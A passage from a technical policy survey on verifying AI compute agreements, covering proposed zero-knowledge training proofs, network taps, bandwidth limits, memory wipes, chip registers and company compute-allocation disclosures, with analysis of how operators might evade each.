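FlashProve proves inference, so a regulator could use it to check that a company serves only approved models, but it provides no evidence about the models' training. A proof of training would also have to cover the backward pass and the weight updates, and link millions of steps. At the same 72-fold overhead, proving the whole 145-day run on the same 20,000 GPUs would take nearly 29 years.

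### A design for proving a large training run

Researchers discussed the same gap at a May 2026 workshop organised by the AI safety groups FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. The workshop summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), describes proofs of which model is running as feasible with current methods and lists evidence about training as a direction for future research.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a design for such evidence the following month. They estimate that building a working proof of concept would take about 36 months, until roughly mid-2029, and that the design would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training. For comparison, they cite an earlier estimate by Baker and colleagues that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive.

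Two changes account for most of the difference. Older systems can only prove calculations with whole numbers, so they prove an approximation of what the GPU did. The new design would encode the GPU's own rounding rules and check its actual results. It would also prove a sample of the results instead of every operation. During training, the GPUs would hash six sets of intermediate results in each layer at every step. The auditor would later pick a step and some random entries in those results, and the operator would prove that these entries were correct.

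The operator would supply three kinds of proof:

- **A proof at the start.** Before training, the operator publishes a combined hash of the training specification, the data and the starting weights. The auditor then picks random items from the data, and the operator proves that it carried out one full training step on them as specified.
- **Proofs during training.** The auditor challenges random steps. Each proof links the weights before a step to the weights after it, so the steps form a chain from the first weights to the last.
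- **Proofs of limits.** The operator commits in advance to a rule, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Every step proof then includes a running total, and the operator can't produce a valid proof once the total exceeds the limit.

The running total is particularly useful for a compute threshold, because the auditor would learn the total without seeing the model's design. But the count begins at the committed starting weights, so it would leave out any earlier training of those weights. The auditor therefore also needs proof that the run began from random weights, as Shavit proposed.

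For each matrix multiplication, the auditor would check 4,605 entries. If at least 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all the errors is at most 10^-20. If only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, the chance of finding an error falls to about 37 per cent.

The 2 to 10 per cent overhead covers only the changes to training itself, so proofs would add to it. By the paper's estimates, a full proof of one step for a model like Llama 3.1 405B would occupy 1,024 GPUs for about seven hours, or roughly 7,400 GPU-hours. At the throughput assumed earlier, the whole training run takes about 26 million GPU-hours, so 300 full proofs would add more than 8 per cent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect proofs to add only a fraction of a per cent, because they would use a mixture of challenges, many of them covering only part of a step.

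Most of that overhead comes from making the GPUs deterministic. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, the slowdown was 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. It would be greater for runs that also split individual layers across GPUs, a common technique for very large models. Current deterministic settings for that technique reduce the bandwidth between the GPUs by 64 to 89 per cent.

The 36-month estimate depends on solving 13 open problems. The riskiest is the backward pass, because nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of a language model's full backward pass in the number format that GPUs use, even for a model with a million parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to redesign the protocol if this turned out to be impossible. The first version would exclude mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning (the newer methods in which a model learns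 from its own scored answers), and runs spread over several data centres. These exclusions cover much of how companies now build their best models.

The estimate may still be too cautious. FlashProve, which Anthropic's model Claude helped build, appeared five months after the design and handled a model about 30 times larger than the largest in the paper's comparison of earlier systems. This progress on inference may not carry over to the backward pass, but it suggests that past computing overhead is a poor guide to future overhead.

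### What each method can show about a run

The table assumes that each method works as its designers intend. For re-execution and Training Witnesses, the auditor's confidence also depends on the number of steps repeated.

| Method | Compute used | Starting weights | Data | Algorithm | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits | No | No | Only the test questions | Only the test program | Its hash and test score |
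| Re-execution of a transcript | Yes, for the recorded run | Yes, and whether a published procedure generated them | Yes, but may miss small additions | Yes | Yes |
| Memorisation tests | No | No | Whether the declared data fit the checkpoints | No | Only a rough link to the declared data |
| Training Witnesses | Yes, from the number and type of updates | Yes | Yes, including whether a given text was used | Yes | Yes |
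| Zero-knowledge design for training (not built) | Yes, as a running total | Their hash | Their hash, and claims about their content | Yes, without revealing it | Its hash |
| FlashProve | No | No | No | No | Whether the committed model produced a reply |

### An honest run does not rule out another

All these methods provide evidence that a particular calculation leads from particular inputs to a particular result. They don't show what else the operator's GPUs were doing. Even a perfect proof of the declared run in the earlier example would not account for the cluster's other 106 million GPU-hours.

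An operator could even copy a checkpoint from the middle of the declared run to other GPUs and continue training there on forbidden data. The declared run's transcript would still be entirely correct, and this second, secret run would need only a fraction of the compute because the declared run had already done most of the training.

A proof of the number of operations also doesn't show how long the GPUs took. Suppose the operator reports 40 per cent utilisation for the run of 10^26 FLOP but reaches 50 per cent. The run then takes 56 million GPU-hours instead of 69 million. The difference is enough for another 2.5×10^25 FLOP, two and a half times the EU's threshold, on GPUs that the auditor believes were busy. Re-execution helps because the auditor can time the repeated segments on the same type of GPU, but a zero-knowledge proof contains no reliable information about when or where the calculation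 took place.

For the same reason, the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compares the operator's hashes with traffic that the auditor captures between the servers, which ties the calculation to particular machines. The hashes alone aren't enough, because an operator could produce a consistent set for a run that never took place on the declared cluster.

An auditor could also try to leave no room in a GPU's memory for a second job. Mauricio Baker of the research institute RAND outlined one such proposal at the AViD workshop. Before starting a declared job, a GPU would have to respond to challenges about data that fill its memory, or prove that it had erased everything. A secret model needs memory too, so the operator would have to move it elsewhere. The memory test by Monfared and colleagues applies a similar idea to a single GPU. To extend this to a whole data centre, the auditor would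 have to challenge every GPU and know about any other memory that could hold a copy of the weights.

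## Facility designs: network taps, chip counts and undeclared compute

An auditor can try to rule out undeclared work on the GPUs it knows about by accounting for everything that leaves the building. Finding other GPUs depends on chip registers, location checks and people who are willing to talk.

### Accounting for everything that leaves

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a system that two rival states could install in existing data centres to monitor known GPUs. The paper is a working draft from MIRI, meant to attract criticism. The equipment should cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Like Shavit, Cankaya assumes an operator who will cheat only if it can avoid detection. Random checks can deter such an operator because a cheater has to get past every one of them.

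The idea is that secret work is of little use if its results can't get out. The GPUs are in closed units, each connected to the outside only through cables fitted with network taps, devices that copy the traffic. For inference, a unit might hold a few hundred GPUs. If the auditor can show that nearly everything leaving a unit was a declared model's reply to a declared request, there is little room for the results of anything else. The system works as follows:

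1. A glass splitter copies the light in each cable. The tap computes hashes of the copied traffic without interpreting it.
2. The hashes travel to the auditor through a converter that the operator controls, which removes any message the tap might have hidden in the light or the timing. Both sides receive copies, so the operator can check that the tap sent only hashes, and the auditor can check that the operator didn't alter them.
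3. The operator keeps the traffic itself inside the building, with a list of the jobs it belonged to.
4. The auditor later picks some of the hashes at random and sends the request over a one-way link to an isolated room in the same building.
5. The operator feeds the matching traffic into at least three small clusters in that room. The operator trusts one of them, the auditor trusts another, and an outside party trusts the last.
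6. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes, reruns the computation, and applies the agreed rules, such as whether the model is on an approved list.
7. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short result goes to both sides, by default just the hashes that passed.

The two states have to agree only on simple parts such as the splitter, and never have to trust the same computer. The splitter is little more than two glass fibres fused together, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. Cankaya chose this approach because arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

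The auditor doesn't need to trust the fast GPUs that do the recomputation. A small, simple device under the auditor's control gives these GPUs a job's inputs but not the output the operator claimed, so a sabotaged GPU can't return the expected answer without doing the work.

An operator who can't produce the traffic behind a hash fails the check outright. A rerun that gives a different output is harder to judge because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. If the clusters' results differ from one another, no result leaves the room and an investigation begins. The two states would have to agree in advance how many such faults to tolerate, because a malicious cluster could leak one bit of information with each deliberate fault.

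### Guards, cables and radio signals

All of this depends on physical security. Someone the auditor trusts has to monitor the perimeter, the people who enter, the devices they touch and the cabling of the taps. Sensors check for radio and acoustic signals that could carry data past the taps. Inspectors examine random samples of the splitters, sensors and seals. Cankaya assumes the equipment was installed correctly and leaves the installation procedure to later work.

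The design therefore avoids the problem that broke attestation, which was that an operator alone with a server could steal its signing key. It does so only by never leaving the operator alone with the servers, which would be a large concession for a state and a larger one for a company that now admits no foreign inspectors to its data centres.

A tap also records only what passes through its own cable. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on the links between racks miss traffic between GPUs inside a rack. That is acceptable for inference, where requests and replies cross the unit's boundary. A large training run involves thousands of GPUs, so either the closed unit has to contain the whole cluster, or the taps have to handle the far heavier traffic between GPUs, probably by sampling it.

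One reply in the online discussion of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute* suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until training checks are ready. An early version could support the claim that a data centre did only inference, but it couldn't describe a training run.

### Which parts exist

Network taps are ordinary commercial products. Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 devices to copy and record the traffic of its Frankfurt exchange (Cankaya). An AI data centre would need a version that hashes traffic at full speed and has almost nothing an attacker could reprogram. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for tapping every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. Several processors check the same hashes, so no single processor has to be trusted by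 all parties.

Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, has gone furthest towards building the system. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. The firm is also testing whether glass splitters work at the speeds of the newest networks. Other parts are further behind:

| Part | State in 2026 |
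|---|---|
| Taps that copy and record traffic | On sale for other uses |
| Taps and recomputation for AI | Amodo is building a pilot |
| Proof that a server's memory has been erased | Amodo has run early tests |
| Filter for hidden messages, hardwired so that nobody can reprogram it | Not built |
| Isolated room with three clusters | A design, with simpler precedents in nuclear inspection |

According to *Fides*, an open-source software imitation of such a tap, Amodo itself graded 17 strands of work the approach needs and marked only four as active. The security of the recomputation servers was among the strands not on track.

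The parts also need testing by people trying to defeat them. Lucid Computing, a startup, is running an 18-month project to do this on H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* lists the targets, which include detecting when the GPUs are moved without authorisation and when network traffic exceeds an approved limit.

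### Sending 2 terabytes through a narrow link

Limiting traffic is simpler than recording it. In ordinary large-scale training, several copies of the model each process part of the batch and have to exchange gradients after every step, while copies that answer customers' requests don't need to exchange data with each other. An auditor could therefore allow inference but obstruct training by capping the speed of the links between groups of GPUs.

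Take a model with a trillion weights. At two bytes per gradient, each copy has 2 terabytes to send. Over a link of 1 gigabit per second, that takes

2×10^12 bytes × 8 ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 16,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours.

If the computation for one step takes ten seconds, the GPUs spend nearly all their time waiting, and a run that would otherwise take 30 days takes about 130 years. The limit would hardly affect inference. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that a unit of 72 GPUs serving a large language model needs about 1.4 megabytes per second, roughly a ninetieth of what this link can carry.

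However, training doesn't have to exchange gradients after every step. With a method called DiLoCo, each copy trains alone for hundreds of steps before the copies combine their changes. SparseLoCo also compresses the changes. The developers of Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights, used it to exchange updates only every 30 steps, compressed 146-fold from four bytes per weight. If the GPUs wait during each transfer, training takes longer by a factor of

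1 + 8S ÷ (B × k × t),

where S is the number of bytes in each exchange, B is the link's speed in bits per second, k is the number of steps between exchanges, and t is the computing time per step. The table applies this to the trillion-weight model, again with ten-second steps. The last column uses a much stricter limit of 1 megabyte per second, the one Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose from their tests.

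| Training method | Data per exchange | Slowdown at 1 gigabit per second | Slowdown at 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every step | 2 TB | 1,600 times | 200,000 times |
| Exchange every 500 steps | 2 TB | 4.2 times | 400 times |
| Exchange every 30 steps, compressed 146-fold | 27 GB | 1.7 times | 92 times |
| Exchange every 500 steps, compressed 146-fold | 27 GB | 1.04 times | 6.5 times |

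So a limit of 1 gigabit per second is almost useless against an operator who exchanges data rarely and compresses it. Even the strict limit might only lengthen a 30-day run to six and a half months.

These figures are somewhat pessimistic for the auditor, because they assume that the model learns as much per step as it would with constant exchanges. Covenant-72B used only 20 copies, whereas 20,000 GPUs divided into racks of 72 would hold 278 copies. Nobody has shown that the combination in the last row works for a model of this size. But such methods have been improving, and an agreement may have to last for years.

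### Testing the limit on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers, each with two NVIDIA A100s. Ordinary training of two small language models produced 2 to 3 gigabytes of traffic per second between the servers, while answering text requests produced about 10 kilobytes. Image generation came closest to the limit, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second.

Training an 8-billion-weight model with DiLoCo, with updates exchanged every 500 steps, cut the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still caused a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which set off the monitor's alarm. An operator could have avoided the spikes by spreading the transfers out, but the monitor also raised an alarm above 2 gigabytes an hour, so sending the 100 gigabytes unnoticed would have taken at least 50 hours.

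The test provides little evidence about hostile operators, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge. Their monitor was a program on the servers it was monitoring, so the operator could have faked its readings. A limit that works against such an operator would need a device on the cable that the operator can't reach. Amodo has built a prototype that uses separate network processors to limit the traffic of individual server trays.

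Legitimate work sometimes exceeds the limit too. Loading the trillion-weight model through a 1-megabyte-per-second link would take 23 days, so the auditor would have to allow a faster route for approved weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending these weights through a server the auditor trusts.

Some kinds of training need little communication. LoRA updates are small, for example. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, and *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* describes how an operator might exploit this. The declared data centre, with 95 per cent of the chips, would generate answers that look like ordinary inference. A hidden site with the other 5 per cent would use those answers to update the model. If the declared cluster had 20,000 GPUs, the hidden site would need about 1,050.

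The hidden site would have to keep sending new weights back. Each 2-terabyte transfer would take 4.4 hours over the faster link and 23 days over the slower one, but compressed or LoRA updates would take much less time. To stop this, the auditor would have to check which model the declared GPUs were running, which requires access to the content of the traffic as well as its volume.

### Erasing what has built up

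GPUs inside a closed unit can communicate at full speed. At the throughput assumed earlier, a unit of 300 GPUs could perform about 3.8×10^24 FLOP in a year. That is below the EU's threshold but nearly four times the strict limit in MIRI's proposed treaty. A secret run inside the unit would need to store its weights, so the auditor could require the operator to erase the unit's memory regularly.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports early tests of how to prove such an erasure. The method uses the same principle as the memory test by Monfared and colleagues, but the data have to fill a whole server. The server calculates the data from a starting number that the auditor sends. When the auditor then asks for random parts of the data, the server has too little time to recalculate them. All the memory has to be full at once, because otherwise an operator could move a secret model from one device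 to another ahead of the wipe.

Amodo filled more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory in a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer. It estimated from speeds measured on H200 hardware that wiping a tray of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes without the disks and about 24 hours with them. A daily wipe would therefore take up about 3 per cent of the GPUs' time if the disks were kept outside the tray, and would be impossible if they stayed in it.

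A daily wipe combined with a limit of 1 megabyte per second would be a serious obstacle. After each wipe, the operator could reload approved weights by the fast route, but could load only 86 gigabytes of anything else before the next wipe. The secret weights of a trillion-weight model wouldn't fit within that limit, though a LoRA update might.

Sampling the traffic restricts the operator further. If 3,000 randomly chosen pieces of traffic all pass, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that at most 0.1 per cent of the total is false. At that limit, the operator of a unit that sends 1.4 megabytes per second could smuggle 1.4 kilobytes per second. At that rate, a single compressed update of 27 gigabytes would take about seven months to send.

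The same arithmetic applies to hidden radio links. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep them below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At 1 kilobit per second, the 27-gigabyte update would take seven years. But even a slow link could leak the operator's trade secrets from the auditor's own cluster in the isolated room, because a valuable secret may be only a few words long. Cankaya therefore wants practically no leakage from that room, which is small enough to guard closely.

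### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues list network taps as one of six layers of verification, each of which could check an agreement on its own if fully developed. The first column of the table is theirs, and the other two apply it to the weaknesses described so far.

| Layer | How an operator might defeat it | What could still expose the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Steal a signing key | Traffic or power use that doesn't fit the signed report |
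| Network taps | Add a secret cable or radio link | Power use that the recorded jobs don't explain |
| Power meters and other sensors | Make hidden work resemble declared work | Recomputation of the recorded traffic |
| Whistleblower programmes | Involve only a few loyal employees | Chips, taps and sensors |
| Interviews with staff | Train employees to lie | Inconsistent accounts, or records from the machines |
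| National intelligence | Conceal the site and its communications | Employees who report it, or chips missing from a register |

Inside a known building, the technical layers compensate for one another's failures quite well. None of them works in an undeclared building, which has no taps or sensors and whose chips send no reports. There, the auditor depends on the methods in the bottom half of the table. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes and interviews need the least new technology, but that nobody knows how well they would work. These methods have more chances to expose a secret project with many participants than one with a dozen.

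Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but this may overstate the independence of taps and sensors, since both rely on guards in the same building. Suppose, using made-up figures, that each catches 80 per cent of hidden runs. If their failures are unrelated, together they miss only 4 per cent. But if there is also a 10 per cent chance that the operator has bribed the guards and can tamper with both, they miss nearly 14 per cent. Adding another device in the same room would help less than a source of evidence that doesn't depend on those guards.

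### Registers and the location of chips

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists control over the movement of AI hardware as one way to verify compute, alongside changes to the chips themselves. Such control requires a register of chips, such as the one Shavit proposed. Baker and colleagues consider it possible to declare whole clusters instead, but say a list of individual chips makes checking easier.

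A register has to be very accurate to rule out a hidden run. If 1 per cent of the chips in a register of ten million are missing, that is 100,000 chips, five times the 20,000 used in the earlier example of a run of 10^26 FLOP in 145 days. To exclude one such run, the auditor would have to account for all but 0.2 per cent of the chips. For a run of 10^25 FLOP in a year, which takes about 790 GPUs, the figure is 0.008 per cent. Many missing chips will have broken, so operators would have to keep broken ones for inspectors to count.

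An accurate register also goes out of date as soon as someone moves a chip. Checks based on the delay of a signed reply might show that a chip hasn't gone abroad, but they are too coarse to show that it is still in the declared hall. Lucid's testbed instead uses a component that starts before the rest of the server and gives it a fixed identity. An inspector can then check the server's location against that identity.

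A hidden chip would probably not respond to the auditor, so the auditor has to treat a missing response as a warning. This works only if few declared chips fail to respond. If 0.1 per cent of ten million chips were switched off or under repair at any time, the auditor would have 10,000 unresponsive chips to investigate, enough to hide a dozen clusters of 790 chips each.

The measures now closest to use have the narrower purpose of stopping smuggling. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software could reveal an illegal export but not an undeclared data centre in a permitted country. Foreign GPU rental companies run the software themselves, so a treaty partner would also need assurance that the companies hadn't altered it.

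The Chip Security Act will lapse if it hasn't become law when a new Congress takes over in January 2027. Even if enacted, it would cover only exported chips, so a foreign auditor would learn nothing from it about chips that stay in the United States or chips that China makes for itself.

### One run, many cloud providers

An operator doesn't need a secret building if it can rent GPUs under different names. Suppose it splits the run of 10^26 FLOP among 20 cloud providers, with 1,000 GPUs at each. Each provider then hosts 5×10^24 FLOP, half the EU's threshold, and has no reason to think the job is part of a larger run.

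Seferis and Fist argued in 2025 that authorities can detect such a run if each provider can classify its own workloads. The providers would report training jobs to a common authority, which could add them up. For this to work, providers would have to report jobs far smaller than the legal limit, and the authority would have to work out that the 20 customers are the same operator. Providers would also need classifiers that can recognize disguised training. The operator could use the same disguise everywhere, so if it fools one provider, it may well fool all 20.

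Traffic between the parts is another clue, because the copies of the model still have to exchange updates. Even with the compression used for Covenant-72B, each site training a trillion-weight model would send 27 gigabytes every few minutes. Encryption hides the content of these transfers but not their size or timing, so if several providers compared records, they might notice customers whose traffic rises and falls together. An operator could smooth out the pattern or exchange updates less often, as in the bandwidth example, but this would slow training somewhat.

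A provider may also be complicit in the scheme. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could oblige providers and their governments to report violations on their own territory. Because they are likely to notice a violation before an international auditor does, their silence would be a reason for suspicion. Providers in countries outside the agreement would not have this duty, so Baker and colleagues propose using export controls and energy policy to keep AI chips concentrated in cooperating countries.

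## Company records: compute logs, disclosures and legal audits

AI companies' teams have to share GPUs, so the companies keep records of their own jobs, as cloud providers do of their customers' jobs. These records can include facts that no sensor measures, such as who started a job and what it was for. But the company writes the records itself, so an auditor needs some way to check them.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies publish regular reports based on such records and let outsiders verify them. Lifland writes for AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The reports would support "pacing", or deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. For example, a company might promise to use at most 15 per cent of its compute to make its models more capable. Competitors would want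 evidence that it was keeping this promise before they slowed down too.

A rule that covered only large training runs would miss most of the relevant work. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that final training runs were a small share of research spending on compute at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. Much of the rest went to experiments. Lifland argues that if a rule delayed only training runs, companies would keep finding better algorithms, and capabilities could jump when training resumed.

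### From a log to a published split

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how the reports could work:

1. **Logging.** The company records every workload, with its GPU-hours, the type of GPU, the time and the person or account responsible. A research job also needs its code and datasets, a link to any AI agent that started it, and links to the jobs it started. An inference job needs the model, the number of tokens and, unless the company has promised not to keep it, the text.
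2. **Classification.** The company converts the GPU-hours of different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and staff then decide which jobs count as capabilities work. The company also estimates idle compute, including spare GPUs, repairs and new racks not yet in use.
3. **Disclosure.** The company publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve.
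4. **Verification.** A third-party auditor checks the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two made-up disclosures, one from a company working at full speed and one from a company that has slowed down:

| Use of compute | Full speed | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the text later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
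| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The second and fourth rows together make up the capabilities share, which falls from 66 to 20 per cent.

The conversion ratios can change the result considerably. Suppose 10,000 H100s serve customers and 10,000 newer chips do research. If each newer chip does the work of four H100s, research takes 80 per cent of the compute. If the company counts each newer chip as 2.5 H100s, it reports 71 per cent.

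The disclosure would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company put outside the capabilities category, chosen in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute outside the category belonged in it, the sample would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one misclassified project. If only a hundredth did, the chance would be 26 per cent for one disclosure, but over 99 per cent across a year of disclosures. These figures assume that readers can recognise a misclassified project from its description.

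In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by about a year (the term means very fast progress driven by AI doing AI research). They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

### Loopholes and the 6 per cent estimate

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They and their colleagues describe several types of loophole:

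- **Hidden compute:** the log leaves out some GPUs.
- **False entries:** a logged GPU does something other than what the log states.
- **Outside compute:** another company does the work and passes back the results, for example as training data.
- **Training on customers' text:** the company learns from inference that it reported as a service to customers.
- **Misclassification:** the company counts capabilities research as something else.
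- **Early preparation:** the company produces data now to train on after a restriction ends.

Some of these don't require anyone to lie. A research team under a cap has an incentive to see its work as safety research, and a manager may buy data from outside without thinking of it as compute. Dean and Larsen therefore want each disclosure to state that the company isn't using outside compute or misclassifying research. They expect executives who had to sign such a statement to investigate their own company more carefully. That would help if staff were misleading the leadership, but not if the leadership itself were dishonest.

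They argue that, with additional measures, an auditor could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under significant adversarial pressure. No company had set up such a system when they published this estimate, so it is untested and best read as a design target.

Even a 6 per cent error would matter. If the figure applies to a company's total compute, a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could misreport the work of 60,000. At the throughput assumed earlier, those GPUs could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 48 days.

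The error would also weaken a cap. A company that reported 15 per cent might really be spending 21 per cent on capabilities. Larsen's best guess in *Plan A* (2026), a list of topics for further research, is that ten times less research compute would make the intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 per cent confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. If the relationship follows a power law, cutting research compute by a factor of r slows progress by a factor of about r^0.78. Cutting the capabilities share from 66 to 15 per cent would then slow progress by a factor of 3.2, compared with 2.4 for a cut to 21 per cent. The cap would still be useful, but it would lose about a quarter of its effect.

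### Checking the log against the machines

Lifland divides verification into two parts. The auditor must check that the visible compute follows the claimed split, and that the company has no other compute. Evidence from the hardware can help with both:

| Claim in the log | Possible hardware evidence | What the auditor still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Total GPU-hours | A register of chips, multiplied by the hours in the period | Whether the company uses GPUs that aren't in the register |
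| These GPUs were idle | Power readings or surprise memory tests | Whether they did small jobs between tests |
| This job was inference | A classifier using telemetry or current probes | Whether the job was a new kind of disguised training |
| This job ran the recorded code on the recorded data | Attested software, or re-execution of a sample | What the job was for |
| This request came from a customer | None | Who sent the request and why |
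| This research didn't improve capabilities | None | How the company will use the results |

The first two rows are the easiest to check. A company with 100,000 GPUs, for example, has 33.6 million GPU-hours in two weeks, and its log entries must add up to that figure. If it reports 7 per cent of those hours as idle but power readings show that the GPUs were working for half of that time, it has to explain about 1.2 million GPU-hours. Over a year, a gap of that size every two weeks would be enough for about 4.4×10^25 FLOP.

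The third row is less certain. The laboratory classifiers usually classified undisguised jobs correctly but sometimes missed jobs disguised in new ways. The UN lists the amount of compute and its allocation as properties that auditors can verify now or soon. That seems right for the amount, but it is true of allocation only for categories that produce different sensor readings.

For the last two rows, relabelling changes nothing that the hardware could record. Suppose the full-speed company in the example relabels a fifth of its capabilities research as "other research". Its reported capabilities share falls from 66 to 53 per cent, but the same GPUs run the same programs, with the same power draw and hashes.

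To check the log against a legal compute threshold, an auditor would also need each job's utilisation because, according to Epoch AI, experiments tend to use GPUs less efficiently than final training runs.

### Research with more than one purpose

Dean and Larsen count any job that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. This broad definition leaves less room for excuses, but somebody still has to decide whether an experiment improves capabilities. They admit that the category is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases. For example, a better method of finding errors in a model's reasoning could make the model both safer and more useful.

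In an earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could draw this line, because companies know more about their research than the regulator does and most research serves both purposes. It suggests requiring companies to publish instead. A company might have to spend at least 70 per cent of its compute on serving outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research, and publish the code and results of that research. The company would then have little reason to use the safety share for capabilities work, since it would pay the full cost and its competitors would share the benefit. An auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published everything.

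It is much easier to check whether research was published than what it was for. But a company might keep its best methods out of experiments it had to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to its real models. AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5 per cent and let auditors approve exceptions. Any capabilities research that took place would also be available to everyone, including foreign competitors, so the policy could speed up some of the companies it is meant to slow down.

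A different type of rule, a "deployment lag", would let a company use a model for AI research only some months after training it. In November 2026, the forum authors elifland and romeo compared this rule with a cap on research compute in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. They rate caps as about equally good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

Even with a lag, the auditor would have to know which model each job used and for what purpose. A proof system such as FlashProve might help to identify the model, but the auditor would also have to know whether the model was doing AI research or, say, answering an employee's question about holiday pay.

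### How reinforcement learning blurs the line

In reinforcement learning, generating the attempts a model learns from (rollouts) is inference, and only the weight update that follows is training in the narrow sense.

This matters because reinforcement learning is no longer a small final stage. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a lecture on training methods, Lambert (2026) reports that on balance it now uses more compute than pre-training, and that much of this compute is inference for rollouts. Lambert gives the example of Beam, a model from Reflection AI. Its pre-training used 6,144 of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs for under four weeks, and its reinforcement learning used about 10,500 for four weeks, with more than 100 million rollouts. Pre-training therefore took at most 4.1 million GPU-hours and reinforcement learning about 7.1 million, or at least 63 per cent of the total for the two stages.

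The share that counts as inference depends on whether it is measured in operations or GPU-hours. If a model with N weights trains once on every token it generates, generation takes 2N FLOP per token and the update takes 6N, so generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. But GPUs usually achieve much lower utilisation when generating text one token at a time than when training. At hypothetical utilisation rates of 10 per cent for generation and 40 per cent for updates, generation would take 57 per cent of the GPU-hours. Its share would be even higher if the company discarded many rollouts without training on them.

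A workload classifier is correct to label rollouts as inference, but the auditor also needs to know whether the outputs are used for training. The same GPU could serve customers in the morning and produce rollouts in the afternoon, using the same model and program. Dean and Larsen log rollouts as internal inference, count them towards capabilities, and have the company mark customer inference that feeds into training.

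Such a mark may depend on later events. If a conversation from December became training data in March, the company's December report would then be wrong, even though it was honest when published. The company would need to correct the log, but allowing corrections would also let a dishonest company rewrite its history unless it had already given the auditor a hash of each version.

Tracing the data backwards is more practical. Rollouts improve a model only once somebody uses them to update its weights, so an auditor who can see every training job and the hashes of its data should be able to use the log to find where those data came from. This fails if the company sends the rollouts to an undeclared site to train on there.

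### Whether to start with inference

These difficulties have led to a dispute about what researchers should learn to verify first. An inference-only rule would let GPUs run approved models but forbid all training. A training rule would allow some training within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the international plan that AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would verify inference first and add verified training later.

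There are good technical reasons for this order. To check an inference-only rule, an auditor needs a list of approved models and doesn't have to judge how large or dangerous a training run is. Inference and training also need very different amounts of data. A million-token prompt takes up a few megabytes, whereas the weights and optimizer state of a trillion-weight model take up more than 10 terabytes. An auditor can therefore require that a job be reproducible from an approved model and a small input, which rules out ordinary training steps without ruling out honest replies. The tools are also further along, since FlashProve proves inference and Sarbakysh and Moskvin have already used network traffic to distinguish ordinary training from inference.

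An inference-only rule could also make an agreement less expensive. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would let the data centres turn back on and earn money from existing models. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the necessary technology is one to two years away. The plan aims for the United States to be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips are in sites it can audit.

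Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, warns against putting all or most technical and political effort into this approach. A government might accept a limit on training but refuse a complete halt, and inference-only tools would then be of little use. Training verification is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue. Lui doesn't call inference-only verification useless or argue for tackling training verification directly.

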